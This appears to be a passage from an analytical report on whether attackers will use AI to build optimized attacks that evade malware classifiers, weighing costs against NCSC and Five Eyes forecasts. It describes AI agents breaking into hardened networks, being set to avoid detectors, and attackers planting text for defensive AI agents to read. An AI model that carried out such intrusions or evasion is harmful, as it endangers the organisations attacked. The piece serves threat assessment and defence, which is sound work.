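AI improves the return on the optimized attack by $28,000, compared with $4,400 for the simple method. The optimized attack is now affordable, but the simple method still earns $900 more, so a sensible criminal would still choose it.

The example shows only that optimized attacks could become affordable without becoming the better choice, and different numbers could reverse the result. With AI, the optimized attack produces ten more successes than the cheaper one, worth $1,000 in total, but costs $1,900 more to set up. It would be the better choice if each success were worth more than $190, if the criminal made more than 1,900 attempts at the same success rates, or if its fixed cost fell below $1,100.

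The most important assumption is that AI nearly doubles the simple method's success rate. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives this some support, because a cheap agent's first attempt worked in nearly two-thirds of all runs, and a search could have added at most another third. But in *LLMalMorph*'s tests, rewriting without feedback helped only a little, and many rewritten programs stopped working.

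### When the optimized attack would win

Better classifiers could make optimized attacks more profitable than the simple method. In the example, if a defender cuts the simple method's success rate from 9% to 8% without affecting the optimized attack, the simple method's return falls to $6,900, just below the optimized attack's $7,000. At a 1% success rate, the simple method would lose $100. A better classifier would probably stop some optimized attacks as well, so the attacker's choice depends on how much more it reduces the simple method's success rate than the optimized attack's.

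A criminal who can't get a simply disguised file past the classifier may still be able to break in by a route that avoids it. The optimized attack has a decisive advantage only where the defender has closed those other routes too, by patching known flaws, making stolen passwords useless and recognising the output of crypting services. Few organisations seem to be close to this. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's 2026 review attributes current weaknesses to years of neglect and a failure to put even basic protections in place.

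Valuable targets could also justify an optimized attack. Suppose an attacker makes only ten attempts, but each success is worth $100,000. Raising the success rate from 9% to 10% then adds $10,000 to the expected return, which easily covers the extra $1,900 of fixed cost. Spies and large ransomware groups have targets like this and tend to have more skill and money than ordinary attackers. They may well adopt optimized attacks first, and such attacks could still remain uncommon overall.

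A seller could make the optimized attack worthwhile even without AI. In the example, a specialist who spent $30,000 developing the attack could sell it to 100 customers for $400 each and make a $10,000 profit. Each customer would then earn $8,600, more than the $7,900 from the AI-assisted simple method. But 100 customers making 1,000 attempts each would give antivirus companies 100,000 chances to notice what the files had in common. If that lowered the success rate to 9%, each customer would earn $7,600, less than with the simple method. AI might help sellers most by letting them run a new search cheaply each time an antivirus company learns to detect the attack.

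### What forecasters have predicted

Gartner's 2020 prediction that adversarial machine learning would feature in 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 is the best-known forecast on the subject, and it was a poor one. Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign of such methods that year. Optimized attacks can be hard to recognise, but adversarial methods are very unlikely to have featured in nearly a third of all cyberattacks without anyone noticing.

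Some versions of the prediction refer to 30% of "AI cyberattacks" instead of all cyberattacks. That could have been closer to the truth, but it was almost impossible to check because nobody had a reliable count of AI cyberattacks or an agreed definition of them. Either way, the forecast was made before coding assistants became useful, so its failure is weak evidence about what attackers will do with much better tools.

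Britain's NCSC has a better record, partly because it has predicted less. In an assessment of the period to 2025, NCSC analysts expected the threat to come from improvements to existing methods. They thought it "highly likely" that only attackers with good training data and other resources would manage the more sophisticated uses of AI. This seems to have been about right for those years, but applying it to 2026 would have meant underestimating criminals. By that autumn, they were running AI agents with what the NCSC, according to Martin, called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who illicitly resell access to commercial models).

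The NCSC's current forecasts come from several publications. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses AI-enabled threats to 2028, continuing a series that previously ran to 2027. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds a forecast from a lecture by Richard Horne, the agency's head. The NCSC also published its annual review on 3 November 2026 and a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its own warning in June, in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

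| Date | Forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI will make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, to 2027 | "almost certainly" |
| June 2026 | Advanced AI models will transform both cyberattack and defence | None given, but "not years, it is months" |
| 2026 lecture | By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | "likely" |
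| November 2026 | By 2028, AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure | "highly likely" |
| November 2026 | By 2028, China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | "highly likely" |
| December 2026 | The latest models could compromise some British company networks | "possible – perhaps likely" |
| December 2026 | Openly downloadable models will match this capability during 2027 | Likely |

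In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. These definitions make the NCSC's forecasts easier to check than most warnings about AI. The phrase "possible – perhaps likely" is not on the scale, and seems to reflect uncertainty about a capability that AISI had only just measured.

Every forecast in the table concerns AI-assisted hacking rather than optimized attacks on classifiers, and most could come true without any such attacks. For example, a criminal who shut down a power company with ransomware written by a language model would fulfil the November forecast about critical infrastructure, even if the company had no machine-learning detector to evade.

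The Five Eyes warning is the most urgent and the hardest to check. The agencies write that the most advanced models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence within months, but describe no event that would show whether they were right. CyberScoop takes the warning to mean that these models' hacking abilities will be widely available within the year, a deadline the agencies don't give, and points out that they cite no secret sources. The agencies were urging company leaders to spend more on security, and a strong warning was more useful for that than a precise one.

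### The case for rapid adoption

AI's hacking ability improved quickly during 2026. Before April, no publicly released model had completed AISI's earlier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. By November, two models could reliably break into the hardened network in its new test. The median cost fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new test to last "for a lot longer". If the cost of optimized attacks falls at a similar rate, a fixed cost that looks too high today might soon be affordable.

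AISI reports that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier tests. The agents in AutoAdvExBench lacked these abilities in early 2025, when they couldn't work out why a gradient was misleading. An agent that can investigate an unexpected result should be better at both breaking into networks and fooling classifiers, although the two tasks differ.

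Ordinary attackers will probably get access to such models soon. AISI's reporting suggests that openly downloadable models are four to six months behind the best commercial ones, which is why the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027. People who download a model can run it without a company's account checks. Criminals can also steal access to commercial models. Unit 42 describes thieves who use exposed credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense, potentially running up millions of dollars in charges. It also says that recent trends suggest some of them are training malicious models of their own. These criminals may pay almost nothing even for a search that takes a lot of computing time.

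Adoption could also be well under way before anybody reports it. On 3 November 2026, Martin reported that experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a rise that had begun in September. The annual review could not have included it, because its figures stop at the end of August. The delay could be longer for optimized attacks, since investigators would have to recognise the optimization search as well as the use of AI.

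Most importantly, attackers will have to get past detectors if AI intruders are as noisy as the NCSC says. Criminals already pay for evasion. If an attacker's agent can break into networks cheaply but keeps setting off alerts, the obvious next step is to have the agent work on avoiding detection, and the attacker has the feedback it needs to do so.

### The case for delay

The simplest reason to expect slow adoption is that the old methods still work. Horne said in November that the danger arose "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. According to Martin, even hackers linked to governments often got in through flaws that already had patches. Such hackers are far more likely than ordinary criminals to have the expertise for an optimized attack, so if they can get by with unpatched flaws, a criminal with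 a coding assistant probably can too.

Attackers are also applying AI to old methods first. Andy Piazza, who leads threat intelligence at Unit 42, said the company had not seen a meaningful change in what AI-assisted attackers could do and that they were using AI for techniques they already used, though he said this was likely to change as more attackers adopted it. His colleague Richard Emerson expected attackers to use AI to find flaws, write malware and make decisions during a break-in, rather than to create entirely new kinds of attack. The NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

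These judgements suggest that attackers will put most of their time and computing into methods that are already profitable, though optimized attacks could still be part of writing malware efficiently. A criminal who has an agent spend the night attacking one company's detector gives up time and computing that could have gone to searching thousands of companies for a forgotten password.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. This advantage is especially important against optimized attacks, which depend on the target changing little between the search and the attack. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A pilot on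 government systems has found hundreds of possible security problems.

But fixing those problems would weaken the main reason for delay. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and replace passwords with passkeys, which are much harder to steal. An organisation that did both would close off many of the easier ways in, giving attackers more reason to target its detectors. If defenders used more AI agents, attackers would also have more models to target, though they might start by planting text for the agents to read, as they already have with AI analysts.

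The NCSC evidently expects many organisations to still have known flaws in old technology in 2028, because it forecasts that attackers will "likely" be using AI to exploit such flaws at scale by then. If it is right, most ordinary attackers will have easier targets for at least another two years. The exceptions would be criminals who specialise in well-defended companies, and the services that sell evasion to other attackers, because neither can switch to targets without a detector.
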